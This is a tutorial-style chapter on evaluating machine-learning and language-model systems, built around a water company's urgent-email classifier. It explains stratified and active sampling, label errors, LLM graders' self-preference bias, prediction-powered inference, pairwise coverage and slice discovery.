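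Developers can overfit a test set much sooner if they see a score for every slice after every attempt. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of criteria, the test-set size needed to track the best scores so far grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria grows too, the required size can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

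The simplest remedy is to use a separate development set for daily work and keep the locked set for the final decision. If people must reuse the locked set, they can limit what each run reveals. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), analysts can query the held-out data only through an algorithm that controls the answers. The method in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) shows an AI agent the decision on each change it proposes, but not the score.

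### Splitting by date

If the company splits its autumn emails at random, messages about the same burst main may end up in both the development and test sets. Splitting by date avoids most of this overlap, since staff develop the prompt on September's emails and test it on November's. It also better matches real use, where the model always receives emails later than the ones its developers had.

Before release, two of the practitioners interviewed by Shome and colleagues test models on data samples with "week-by-week" shifts, to imitate the drift they see in production. One of them started with popular regions, then widened the test to a whole country and eventually a continent. The interviews don't establish how well these tests predicted later performance. Tests that replay past data can include only changes that have happened before.

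### Over-sampling rare cases

A random sample of 400 cases contains about 40 of a type that makes up 10% of traffic, which is too few to measure accuracy on that type well. Testers can deliberately draw more of them. They divide the frame into strata (groups that don't overlap), sample at random within each, and weight the results by each stratum's share of real traffic:

overall accuracy = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + Wₖpₖ

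variance = W₁² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + … + Wₖ² × pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ

Suppose a model gets 95% of 200 routine cases and 70% of 200 rare cases right. The plain average is 82.5%, but if routine cases make up 90% of traffic, the weighted estimate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. The variance of this estimate is the sum of W²p(1 − p)/n over the strata, where W is a stratum's share of traffic, p is the model's accuracy on the sampled cases and n is the number of them. In this example the variance is 0.81 × 0.0475/200 + 0.01 × 0.21/200 ≈ 0.000203, so the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points.

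Other ways of dividing 400 cases have different strengths:

| Routine cases | Rare cases | Standard error, overall | Standard error, rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 360 (in proportion to traffic) | 40 | 1.3 points | 7.2 points |
| 324 | 76 | 1.2 points | 5.3 points |

The last row uses Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum cases in proportion to W × √(p(1 − p)) to make the overall estimate as precise as possible. The equal split loses little overall precision and measures the rare cases far better. These figures depend on the traffic shares being right. If rare cases were 20% of traffic, overall accuracy would be 90%.

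Testers must be able to assign cases to strata before labelling them. The water company can't over-sample urgent emails directly, because only a labeller can identify them, but it can over-sample emails that the keyword filter flags. Suppose it labels 500 flagged emails, of which 200 are urgent, and the model finds 196 of those. It also labels 500 unflagged emails, of which 4 are urgent, and the model finds 3. Pooling the two samples gives a sensitivity of 199/204, or 97.5%. But flagged emails make up half of the pooled sample and only 80 of every 1,000 emails in real traffic. In real traffic, the model would find about 36.9 of 39.4 urgent emails per 1,000, or 93.7%, which is below the pass mark of 95%. If the model had found the fourth urgent unflagged email, the estimate would have been 98.4%, so the company needs to label more unflagged emails before it decides.

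### Active testing

Active testing extends this idea by giving each case its own probability of selection. A second model, called a surrogate, estimates how likely the tested model is to be wrong on each unlabelled case. The tester draws cases one at a time, favouring those with a high expected error, and asks an expert to label them. Since this picks out hard cases, the plain average would overstate the model's error, as *Active Testing* (2021) confirmed in an experiment. The usual correction is an estimator called LURE:

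estimated error = (1/M) × [v₁L₁ + … + v_M L_M]

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × qₘ) − 1]

N is the number of cases in the pool, M is the number to label, Lₘ is the penalty on the m-th case drawn, and qₘ is the probability of drawing that case. If every remaining case is equally likely to be drawn, every weight v is 1. When M is small compared with N, a case with twice that probability of being drawn gets a weight of about one half. With these weights, the estimate is unbiased for the pool, so the pool must represent real traffic.

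In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used active testing on text classification. With the same number of labels, its estimates typically had 25–50% less error than those from random sampling. The surrogate could be a model a tenth of the size of the one under test, given a few labelled examples in its prompt.

The method gives misleading estimates when the surrogate is confidently wrong about which cases are easy. A case with a twentieth of the average chance of selection has a weight of about 20. If it turns up among 100 labelled cases and the model got it wrong, it alone adds about 20 percentage points to the estimated error rate. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that two versions of LURE failed to beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks where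 models write out their answers. They attribute this to such weights. They did better by grouping questions into strata according to how much a surrogate's ten answers to each question disagreed in meaning, which took 22.9% fewer labels on average than random sampling for the same precision.

Incorrect labels do similar damage. In the one clear failure that Berrada and colleagues investigated, 75% of the 45 cases with the highest penalties had incorrect labels, and the problem went away once they filtered out high-penalty cases.

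Mixing in some purely random selection limits the weights. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) do this in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* so that every case has some chance of selection. If a tenth of the probability is spread evenly across the pool, no weight can exceed 10. They also guess every label in the pool with a model that takes little compute to run. The guesses reduce the variance, and the expert labels keep the estimate unbiased. These methods are worthwhile when each label takes a specialist an hour. For 400 emails that a duty team can label in a couple of days, random or stratified sampling is easier to run and explain.

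### Privacy limits on logs

Some organisations may not keep the inputs at all. One practitioner told Shome and colleagues that with sensitive client data "it's fundamental that we don't store any information". These teams rely on weaker signals such as user feedback, which comes only from people who choose to give it. The rules also depend on what the data is used for and where. Sanayei and colleagues suggest that research ethics may not require a hospital to anonymise images it uses for quality improvement, but they leave the decision to local policy.

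Requiring consent can bias a sample, because customers who agree to the use of their emails may differ from those who refuse. Suppose the customers behind 70% of emails agree, and the model sorts 96% of those emails correctly. Its accuracy on all emails could then be anywhere from 67%, if it gets all the remaining emails wrong, to 97%, if it gets them all right. The extremes are unlikely, but labelling more emails from the customers who agreed would not narrow the range. The company can compare the two groups on facts it may lawfully use, such as language, month and type of account. If the groups differ, it can reweight the sample, though this corrects only for differences in those facts.

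Redaction also changes the inputs. If the company deletes health details, an email about a home dialysis machine may lose the sentence that makes it urgent. Staff could instead replace the health details with invented ones, keeping whatever determines the right answer, and mark the emails as edited.

Another option is to score the model on emails as they arrive. A duty officer labels each sampled email while dealing with it, and the software stores only the date, the language and whether the model's label matched the officer's. The company doesn't need to keep the messages, but it can't test the next version of the model on those emails or recheck a doubtful label.

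## Establishing the correct answers

Once the water company has drawn its test emails, somebody has to decide which ones were urgent. Errors in these reference answers distort the score even if the sample is perfect, so the company also needs to know roughly how many there are.

### Where reference answers come from

| Source | Example | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Whether a reported leak damaged a building | Low if somebody already records them | Weeks to years | People act on the prediction and change the outcome |
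| A better measurement | A biopsy after a suspicious scan | High, and sometimes risky for the patient | Days to weeks | Few errors, but often only suspicious cases get one |
| Expert panel | Three duty officers reading each email | High | Days to weeks | Experts disagree, or share a blind spot |
| Existing records | The priority that staff gave each email last year | Low | None | Gaps, vague wording, labels made for another purpose |
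| Automatic checks | Running a program that a model has written | Very low once the checks exist | Seconds | Faults that the checks don't cover |

Outcomes can mislead, even though they look like the most objective source. If the duty team repairs a leak within the hour, the building stays dry and, judging by the outcome, the email would seem never to have been urgent. Outcomes can also arrive very late. Klontzas and colleagues note that data on interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, may take years to collect. Such delays also complicate monitoring after release.

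Existing records take little effort to obtain because somebody already made them for another purpose, but that also makes them less reliable as correct answers. According to Sanayei and colleagues, radiology reports often omit findings that the radiologist thought irrelevant, and their wording is inconsistent. Sanayei and colleagues would prefer radiologists to record the answer when they first flag a case. The water company's old priorities have a different flaw, because staff assigned them to emails that the keyword filter had already sorted. The labels therefore probably contain some of the filter's mistakes.

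Expert panels are hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested language models on executives' decisions, warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available. The problem is greatest when experts judge a model's written answers, because every new model writes new answers that need judging. When experts label the cases themselves, such as by deciding whether an email is urgent, the same labels can be used to test any number of models.

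Automatic checks work well when software can verify that an answer is right. Unit tests, for example, can run code written by a model on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. But if no test includes an empty list, a program that crashes on empty lists can still pass.

### Two labellers and an adjudicator

Evaluators usually measure how reliable people's labels are by having two people label the same cases independently. For example, two duty officers might label 200 emails, many of them flagged by the filter, without seeing each other's answers or the model's.

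| | Officer B: urgent | Officer B: ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A: urgent | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Officer A: ordinary | 6 | 154 | 160 |
| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

They agree on 184 emails, or 92%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Officer A labels 20% of the emails urgent and Officer B 18%, so if they handed out labels at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.82 = 69.2% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

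kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) ≈ 0.74

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

The correction matters most when one label is rare. If each officer had called only 10 of the 200 emails urgent, and only two of those emails were the same, they would still agree on 184 emails (92%). But kappa would be about 0.16, because they rarely agreed on which emails were urgent.

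A third, more senior officer can then adjudicate the disputed emails. If each labeller is independently wrong on 5% of emails, they disagree on 9.5% and are both wrong on 0.25%. An adjudicator who gets 5% of the disputes wrong leaves about 0.7% of the final labels wrong. For 400 emails, this takes 800 first labels and about 38 adjudications. The true error rate will probably be higher, since disputed emails tend to be difficult. Also, two officers who learned the same mistaken rule will agree on the wrong answer, and the adjudicator won't see those emails.

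### When experts legitimately disagree

Some disputes result from slips, such as an officer overlooking the last line of an email. Others arise because the procedure doesn't specify something, such as whether "low pressure since this morning" is urgent. In those cases, the company can add a rule and relabel the affected emails.

Reasonable experts would still disagree on some emails, and accepting only one answer would penalise the model for a defensible choice. The company could accept either answer for those emails, or keep every officer's vote and measure how often the model agrees with an officer picked at random. No model can reach 100% on the second measure. If officers split 60 to 40 on a tenth of the emails and agree on the rest, the best possible score is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 60% = 96%. With either method, the company should decide which emails are contested before it looks at the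 model's outputs, because otherwise it will be tempted to call the model's mistakes matters of opinion.

### What wrong labels do to the score

Take a yes-or-no task on which a model is right 95% of the time and the labels are wrong 5% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

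If 5% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong at random, a perfect model would score 95% and a model with 97% true accuracy would score 92.3%, so a company could mistake a good model for a mediocre one. Comparisons between models would be less affected, because a 2-point gap in true accuracy would shrink only to 1.8 points.

Labelling errors lower measured sensitivity far more when the condition is rare. If 40 of 1,000 emails are urgent and labellers get 5% of each kind wrong, they label 38 of the urgent emails urgent, along with 48 ordinary ones. A model with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags about 36 of the 38 and 5 of the 48, so its measured sensitivity is 41 out of 86, or 48%. Even with 1% of labels wrong, it would be only about 78%. A second check on every email labelled urgent is therefore worth the company's time.

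Independent errors make a good model look worse, but shared errors make it look better. In general:

measured accuracy = 1 − (model's error rate) − (labels' error rate) + 2 × (share of cases where both are wrong)

If the model and the labels are each wrong on 5% of cases, the model scores 90.5% when the errors are independent and 100% when they fall on the same cases. A model can share errors with its labels if it learned from the same faulty records, or if the labellers saw its output first. The risk is obvious when another model supplies the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested an automated judge of code quality on 54 cases. Human experts scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so for most cases the agreement figures measured agreement with a model. All the agents and judges also came from a single model family.

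Sanayei and colleagues recommend that a radiologist review the model's false positives and false negatives. In their own test, this uncovered serious failures, including a missed pneumomediastinum (air trapped in the middle of the chest). Such a review can also correct labels. In the example with independent errors, correcting every disputed case would bring the score to 95.25%, very close to the true value. But the review misses errors that the model and the labels share, and if they shared every error, there would be no disputed cases to review. It's therefore worth also rechecking a random sample of the cases where they agree.

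### Following up only the flagged cases

Verification bias arises when a model's output affects which cases get a reliable reference answer. For instance, doctors may biopsy patients whose scans the model flags as suspicious and send the others home, so they learn about false alarms long before they learn about missed cancers.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 emails are urgent, and a model flags 32 of them along with 96 ordinary ones. Staff read the 128 flagged emails at once and leave the other 872 in the slow queue. Two of the eight customers whose urgent emails the model missed call to complain. The company now knows of 34 urgent emails, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 94% (32 of 34) when it is actually 80% (32 of 40).

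The company can correct this by labelling a random share of the unflagged emails and weighting the results, as with the stratified sample of flagged and unflagged emails. If it reads a quarter of the unflagged emails, it will find two of the eight misses on average. Each counts as four, which brings the estimate back to 32/40, or 80%.

### Graders for written answers

Suppose the company also wants the model to draft replies to ordinary emails. Many different replies could be good, so a single reference answer isn't enough to judge them. People can judge each reply, but when there are thousands, companies often use a grader, which is a model that judges another model's outputs.

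The grader needs a rubric, a written list of criteria. The company's might be:

- The reply answers the question the customer asked.
- Every amount and phone number matches the company's current records.
- Any offer of compensation follows the company's policy.
- The reply is in the customer's language.

A reply fails if it misses any of the requirements. The grader also needs the records and the policy, because it can't check details such as a phone number without them.

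Scales with few levels are safer than fine ones. In an earlier benchmark, GPT-4's scores out of ten separated only three levels of quality when compared with human scores, so *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) scored answers 0, 1 or 2.

Staff can refine the rubric on one batch of replies, but they need a fresh batch to validate the grader. They draw replies at random from the same inbox, judge them without seeing the grader's verdicts, and then compare their verdicts with the grader's. Here, sensitivity is the share of bad replies that the grader fails, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. Results from another setting are a weak substitute, because a grader that works well on English questions about bills may do badly on Welsh emails about leaks.

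### How reliable graders are

How often models agree with people varies widely between tasks. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as the evaluators agreed with each other. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the newer GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between two chatbot replies in 68.34% of cases. If each reply is preferred half the time, that is a kappa of about 0.37.

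A grader can also miss most problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a grader in a live system of agents that carry out transactions recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. When such a grader reports no failures, the true failure rate could still be high, and only independent human labels can put an upper limit on it.

Several studies have found that models used as graders favour their own outputs. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model would not appear biased just because its answers were better. All eight favoured their own answers,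 by 1.22 places on average, with a range from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither removing the rubric nor revealing the models' names did much to reduce the bias. It was 1.26 places when the graders ranked answers without a rubric, and revealing the names reduced it by only about 0.09 places. Longer answers also ranked higher, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Physicians had not finished their own blinded review, so the experiment shows that the graders differ from one another in a consistent direction, but not how far each is from expert opinion.

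Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested language models as graders on criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas", so they knew which verdicts were wrong. When an output failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if it was their own. On a programming test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own outputs, but 97% of its verdicts there were correct, so the ratio compares small error rates. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, though the reference verdicts came from a majority vote of five models. Using a panel of graders from different model families reduced the bias in their tests but did not remove it.

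Models don't always favour their own text when grading. Some of Pombal and colleagues' graders marked their own HealthBench answers more harshly than other models'. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment on "AI–AI bias" and detected only a general preference for model-written text, with no extra preference for a model's own. That general preference would still be a problem if the water company compared the model's drafts with replies written by its staff, and using a grader from another model family would not remove it.

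### Correcting a grader's failure rate

If the company knows a grader's error rates, it can correct for them. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from disease screening, does this. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in a form suited to failure rates:

true failure rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is 1 − specificity. Suppose the grader fails 8% of the model's replies, and has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

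(0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 3.5%

Suppose 35 of 1,000 replies are bad. The grader marks about 32 of them as failures, along with about 48 of the 965 good replies, so more than half of the about 80 failures it reports are false alarms.

The result depends heavily on the specificity. At 92% instead of 95%, the formula would give a failure rate of zero. The company must estimate specificity from a limited number of human labels, so the corrected rate needs a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance:

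variance = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the observed failure rate among N graded replies, θ is the corrected rate, s is sensitivity, c is specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and bad replies that people have labelled. If the grader judges 5,000 replies and people label 250 others chosen at random, about 241 of those 250 will be good and 9 bad. The 95% margin is about 3.3 percentage points either side of 3.5%. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty about specificity, so running the grader on more replies would barely reduce it.

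*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. The grader had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval, the researchers recalculated the result 10,000 times, redrawing the papers and the error rates each time. They had measured those rates without any pairs from two human reviewers. They describe their assumption that the rates also hold for such pairs as plausible but untested.

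That assumption can fail badly when the company compares models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two graders mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the graders' raw verdicts put it 11.5 and 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one set of error rates for both models put it 22 and 33 points behind. The graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Their Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so a low value magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

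Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, before trusting a corrected comparison. Self-preference is one reason J might differ between models. The water company would therefore need to label some replies from every model or version it compares. If it tests only one version and measures the grader on that version's replies, the measured error rates already include the effect of any self-preference.

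### Prediction-powered inference

The 250 human labels could also have given an estimate on their own. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of machine labels. It starts from the machine's average and subtracts the machine's average error, as measured on the cases that people have labelled:

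estimate = (grader's failure rate on N unlabelled replies) − (grader's failure rate on n labelled replies − people's failure rate on those n replies)

Suppose the grader marks 8% of 5,000 unlabelled replies as failures. Of the 250 labelled replies, it marks 21 (8.4%) as failures and people mark 10 (4%). The estimated failure rate is 8% − (8.4% − 4%) = 3.6%.

If both sets are random samples of the same traffic, the grader's failure rate has the same expected value in each. The two cancel on average, leaving the rate that people would find. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the grader is, provided nobody tuned the grader on those 250 replies. A bad grader only makes it less precise:

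variance = (variance of grader's label − human label)/n + (variance of grader's label)/N

An estimate from n human labels alone has a variance of (variance of human label)/n. The method therefore saves labels only when the grader's errors vary less than the labels do. When failures are rare, a grader that looks accurate may not meet this condition, because a 5% false-alarm rate adds more noise than the few real failures do.

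Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = people's rate on n replies + λ × (grader's rate on N replies − grader's rate on n replies)

With λ = 0, this ignores the grader, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. The analyst chooses λ from the data to minimise the variance. For the company's grader, with 250 human labels, 5,000 machine labels and a true failure rate of 3.5%, the approximate 95% margins are:

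| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 2.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 3.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ± 2.9 points |
| PPI++, λ ≈ 0.37 | ± 1.9 points |

Only PPI++ does better than using the human labels alone. Without the grader, people would have to label about 367 replies to match it. When there are many machine labels, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between human and machine labels, which is about a third here. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) derive the same rule for comparing two systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, using the correlation between differences in the systems' scores.

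Other research also suggests that a grader has to be very good to justify the Rogan–Gladen correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction in large samples when both sets come from the same population. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous chatbots' replies. With all seven, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was less precise than using the same number of human labels directly. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to make the Rogan–Gladen estimate more precise than the human labels alone.

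Lee and colleagues show in a simulation that the Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when the failure rate changes. Suppose the company labels its 250 replies in autumn and applies the results to winter, when the true failure rate has risen to 10%. The grader will fail 13.5% of winter replies if its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. On average, Rogan–Gladen gives 10%, the original prediction-powered estimate gives 9%, and PPI++ with its autumn weight gives only 5.6%, because it relies mostly on the old human labels. To use PPI++ in winter, the company has to label a random sample of winter replies.

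## Which conditions to cover and how many cases to use

A random sample of the water company's emails gives a fair estimate of how well a model sorts them on average. But it may contain hardly any of the emails on which a mistake would do the most harm, so the company has to divide its labelling time between typical emails and unusual ones.

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, describes a random sample of 346 chest X-rays from an emergency department. Only four showed a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and the AI found three of them. Its negative predictive value (the share of cleared patients who didn't have the condition) was 99.7%, but a program that cleared everybody would have scored 98.8%. Finding three out of four is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 19% to 99%. *Rethinking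 radiology AI benchmarks* therefore calls for separate test sets for rare conditions, with minimum performance levels for the severe ones.

A set of hard cases can't show how often a failure will happen in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to predict whether several kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new OpenAI model. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on prompts chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them got the direction right in 7 of the 13, about as often as chance. Predictions based on a representative sample of conversations got it right in 12.

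Reweighting can correct for deliberate over-sampling. In breast screening, *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* found that, after reweighting, sets enriched with cancers gave results statistically similar to those from full cohorts. Hand-picked cases have no known selection rate, so testers can't reweight them and have to report their results separately, condition by condition.

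### Conditions from the claim and from past failures

The first conditions to cover are those in the written claim. The water company's claim covers two languages, household and business customers, and three months, so the test needs enough emails from each language, customer type and month. The company can then add conditions that make a mistake worse, such as a customer on home dialysis, and conditions that make an email harder to read, such as a long complaint that mentions brown tap water only in its last line.

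Testers can only break down results by information that somebody has recorded. Sanayei and colleagues did not report their X-ray results by ethnicity because the hospital group doesn't routinely collect that information.

Complaints, incident reports and the keyword filter's known misses are another good source of test cases. But scores on past failures are easy to misread, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose a model sorts each of 50 difficult emails correctly 60% of the time. If staff collect the emails it got wrong and run the same model on them again, it will get about 60% of them right. A new version that scored 60% on those emails would therefore look like a great improvement even if it were no better than the old one.

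It's better to group related failures into a slice than to treat each one as a separate test. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) argues that one failed case reveals little about a system built on a language model, while an overall average hides which behaviour has changed. Its method automatically groups similar cases that the system mostly passes or mostly fails.

### Combining two or three conditions

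A model might handle Welsh emails and long emails well but fail on long Welsh emails. Testing every combination requires many more cases with each condition added. With three topics, three lengths, two languages and two types of customer, the water company would have 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations to cover.

Pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of values appears together somewhere in the test. Nine combinations are enough here:

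| Topic | Length | Language | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Short | English | Household |
| Leak | Medium | Welsh | Household |
| Leak | Long | English | Business |
| Lost supply | Short | Welsh | Household |
| Lost supply | Medium | English | Business |
| Lost supply | Long | English | Household |
| Bill | Short | English | Business |
| Bill | Medium | English | Household |
| Bill | Long | Welsh | Business |

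At least nine combinations are needed, because the three topics and three lengths alone form nine pairs. The saving grows with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen ones cover every pair of values.

Testers can leave out any impossible combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example of the same size as the water company's. Constraints rule out two of the 36 combinations, and nine of the remaining 34 cover every valid pair.

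*TestifAI* (2026) points out that the method assumes most failures involve only a few conditions at once. The nine rows above include no long Welsh email about a leak, so they would miss a fault that occurs only when all three conditions are present. Covering every set of three values would take 18 combinations.

The guarantee also depends on how testers define the conditions, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains for models that answer questions about images. If the water company combined language and length into one condition with six values, and topic and customer into another, pairwise coverage would again require all 36 combinations.

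A model that is right 90% of the time needs several test cases per combination, whereas ordinary software often needs only one run. With 20 emails per combination, the company would label 180 emails for pairwise coverage and 720 for the full grid. The 180 would include 60 in Welsh, enough to reveal a serious weakness in that language. Accuracy on the 180 would not be an estimate of average accuracy in real traffic, because the nine combinations are not equally common there.

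### Finding slices that nobody listed

Every list of conditions leaves out some important ones. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways to find them.

In the first method, a specialist lists the subtypes of a condition in advance and labels the test cases by subtype. The researchers did this for a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures on X-rays overall. The model found only 90.0% of the subtle fractures and 91.1% of those in a less common position. This method can only find subtypes the specialist thinks of.

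In the second approach, a specialist looks through the model's errors for a pattern. A radiologist who did this for a chest X-ray model noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. It had probably learned to detect the drain. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set already had one, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than untreated patients, who were in much more danger.

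In the third, software looks for groups of similar cases with high error rates. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, describe the usual steps:

1. Run the test cases through the model and record its internal representation of each one, usually the numbers that feed its final layer.
2. Compress these numbers into fewer dimensions, if necessary.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to group cases with similar numbers.
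4. Rank the groups by error, and have people examine the worst ones.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple version of this method on the pneumothorax cases. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error group but only 17% in the high-error group, so a person comparing the two groups would have had a good chance of spotting the pattern. The same method did not separate the known subtypes in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

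Olesen and colleagues found a condition that was new to them, the presence of heart monitor cables, while studying their model for detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Among patients without atelectasis, the cables appeared in 95% of the images they checked from the group where the model performed worst, compared with 10% from the group where it performed best. Their work also offered an explanation for a difference in how well models detect pneumothorax in men and women. Once they gave both sexes the same share of images with chest drains, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

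A buyer often can't see a model's internal numbers. The method in *Domino* (2022) uses a separate model to represent the inputs, so it needs only outputs from the model under test.

Groups found in this way still need checking, because some may have high error rates by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases everywhere, and software divides 1,000 cases into 50 groups of 20. Even if the groups are meaningless, there is an 89% chance that at least one will have an error rate of 25% or more. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) also warn in *CB-SLICE* that some groups reflect noise, and they rank groups by how similar their cases and errors are.

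People can also misread a group of similar cases. When *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) showed people the groups that such tools produce, different people formed different theories about the same group. Even when a description matched most of a group's images, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images of that kind. The water company should therefore write down its theory, such as "the model misses leaks in emails that begin with a billing question", and test it by labelling new emails that fit the description.

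### Why two models with the same score can differ

Choosing conditions carefully matters even when the training data seem to match the deployment context. A training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification, because the data and procedure don't determine which of these models training produces.

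Researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary images also poorly predicted which of the 50 classifiers would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

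The same thing happened with a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions that differed only in their random starting values at the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set. Small samples vary more by chance, and there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. But a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (p = 0.007).

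Underspecification can give two models from the same training procedure different weaknesses that neither the vendor nor the buyer chose. This differs from a shortcut that training rewards. For example, if doctors draw ink marks around suspicious moles, every model that scores well on those photographs may learn to use the ink.

A vendor's results for one version may therefore not apply to a retrained version, even if the two have identical headline scores. The buyer needs to test the exact version it will use, under the conditions that could separate it from its rivals. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test for this:

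- Compare accuracy across slices of an existing test set, such as different skin types.
- Test on data that differ in a specific way, such as images from a new camera or with simulated snow.
- Change one detail of a case and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

For the third kind, the water company could take an urgent email from a household and rewrite it as if it came from a shop. The model should still label it urgent.

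Disagreement between models helps show which conditions need more cases, and measuring it takes no labels. In D'Amour and colleagues' tests, pairs of image classifiers disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary images and 50.9% of images showing the same kinds of objects in unusual positions and settings. If two versions of the company's model disagree far more often on Welsh emails than on other emails, at least one version is making many mistakes on the Welsh ones. Agreement is weaker evidence that the versions are accurate, because both may be making the same mistakes.

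### Intervals for small samples

Once the company has chosen its slices, it has to decide how many cases to label in each. A score on a sample is uncertain, and a 95% confidence interval is usually used to show this. Across many repeated samples, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

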